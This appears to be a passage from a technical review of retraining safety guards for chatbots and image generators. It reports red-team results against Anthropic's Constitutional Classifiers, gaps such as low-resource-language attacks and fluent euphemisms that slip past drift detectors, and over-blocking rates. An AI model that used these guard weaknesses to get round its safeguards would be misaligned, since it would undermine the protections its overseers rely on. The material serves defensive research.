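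From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. Two rounds of retraining failed to fix it because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. An image service whose generator understands many languages could easily have the same problem.

These results show that a team can catch up with an attack within a day of confirming it, but not how long the fix lasts, because Ming and colleagues didn't have an attacker try to get past each new version.

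Retraining also can't start until somebody notices the failure. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guard that updates itself when prompts look unlike those it knows. In Ming and colleagues' tests, its detector never reacted to either kind of false claim, because these read like ordinary text. Its F1 on claims about territory was 18.8%. Fluent euphemisms for forbidden pictures could go undetected for the same reason. An image service has a second source of warnings, though, because any picture the image checker blocks may point to a prompt the filter should have caught.

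### Constitutional Classifiers: a cheaper guard with fewer refusals

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which protect its Claude chatbots. The tests concern requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's text and another for the chatbot's output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what is harmful and what is allowed. The company can generate training data for a new threat by changing the constitution.

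Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three successors. People attacked each system, and a find counted as high-risk if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Costs are relative to the earlier design:

| System | High-risk finds | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
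| Separate guards for input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One guard that sees both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small guard first, larger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system needs much less computation. It uses a tiny classifier that monitors the chatbot's internal activity, much as some newer detectors monitor an image generator's, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger guard. Because the classifier passes doubtful cases on instead of refusing them, it can flag traffic on fairly weak evidence without blocking many users.

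The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize the almost eightfold drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. But their table gives 0.073% for the earlier design, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

The evidence on attacks is weaker than the table might suggest. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 finds on average, with a 12% chance of at most one. But the three newer systems together had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design, so the newer designs are probably stronger as a group.

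Nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Experts working outside the reward scheme found such attacks on the previous system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The time attackers took to find an attack didn't rise steadily. The one attack that got answers to all eight questions against the combined guard took 100 hours to find. High-risk attacks on the next system took 33 hours on average, and the only high-risk attack on the final system took 30.

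These improvements provide little evidence about retraining on attack prompts. After testing exposed weaknesses in the earlier design, Anthropic changed what information the guard received. The combined guard was of the same type as the old input guard and wasn't specially trained for its new task, yet the rate of high-risk finds halved. An image service could try something similar by giving its image checker the prompt as well as the picture, as Muneer and Woo's filter does. But it probably wouldn't achieve a refusal rate of 0.05%, because it has to ban many more subjects and some of them are hard to define.

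### Forgetting earlier attacks

Fine-tuning a guard on new attacks changes the same parameters it uses to detect old ones, so the guard can lose earlier abilities. The usual remedy is replay, or mixing old examples into the new training data. Ming and colleagues also train a fresh copy of the base model in every round, using the new examples and everything they kept from previous rounds. Five rounds after their guard learned to handle classical Chinese, its F1 on classical Chinese had fallen by less than half a point. If a round goes badly, the developer can return to the previous version.

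Replay makes each round require more compute as the data grow. Ming and colleagues limit this by dropping many of the examples that the current guard handles easily. They didn't train a version without the old data, so they didn't measure how much forgetting replay prevented.

Replaying old attacks during retraining may not always be necessary. Qi and colleagues started each round from the previous guard and trained it on that round's 500 examples. Later guards still resisted the earlier attackers better than earlier guards had. The attacker kept its old disguises as it gained new ones, so the new batches could have kept including old kinds of attack, which would have much the same effect as replay. *AdaptiveGuard* also reports that a single guard kept its earlier defences as it learned from ten attacks in sequence.

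Sangfor's rule for releasing a new version of its guard allows performance on earlier threats to decline gradually. A version can go live if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and its score on every earlier threat is within 5 points of the previous version's. A guard could therefore lose 4 points on the same threat in each of five successive rounds, 20 points in all, and still pass every time. This didn't happen in the six published rounds. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one would prevent it.

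### Creeping over-blocking

Repeated retraining can also gradually increase the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks. Suppose a prompt filter blocks 1% of harmless prompts and each round of retraining adds 0.3 percentage points, so that it blocks 4% after ten rounds. A developer who tests the filter on 1,000 harmless prompts after each round would see only three more refusals each time, and could easily put them down to chance.

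Harmless training examples are the main protection. In Qi and colleagues' standard training, nine out of ten examples are harmless, and half of those wear the same disguises as the attacks. They also trained guards without the disguised harmless prompts and without any harmless prompts:

| Harmless examples in training | Ordinary questions blocked | Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones blocked |
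|---|---|---|
| Plain and disguised | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| Plain only | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| None | 41.8% | 75.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more unsafe prompts than the full one, so a developer who looked only at detection would have preferred a guard that blocks four in ten ordinary questions. Even the full version blocked one in five of the harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, so plenty of harmless data doesn't eliminate false positives.

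Training only on examples that are difficult for the current guard can also make the new guard worse. When Ming and colleagues tried this for gambling, the new guard blocked 8.8% of harmless prompts and caught 89.9% of unsafe ones. Adding back some of the easy examples improved these figures to 1.5% and 98.9%. An operator who retrains an image filter only on its mistakes could therefore get a filter that raises more false alarms and catches fewer unsafe images.

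Guards that compare new prompts with stored attacks tend to refuse harmless requests that resemble those attacks. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing each reason to block a request with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless one, rather like Latent Guard's safe twins. On a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, its guard refused 7% to 14% of the harmless requests, while earlier guards refused 28% to 85%.

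A developer can detect drift that builds up over many rounds by running every version on the same harmless test set and comparing its results with those of the first version as well as the previous one. Ming and colleagues tracked six public safety benchmarks in this way, and the average F1 rose slightly, from 85.3% to 86.8%. A separate false positive rate would be more useful than F1 for this purpose.

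For an image service, the harmless set should include examples that are easy to misclassify, such as hot dog stands, along with prompts in every language the generator understands and pictures for the image checker. The developer has to keep this set out of training and sample recent requests too, because an old set doesn't cover newly popular uses. The samples need to be large, because the changes can be small. Between Anthropic's last two systems, refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% of real traffic, or 14 more per 100,000 requests. A test with 1,000 harmless prompts would almost certainly have missed this increase.
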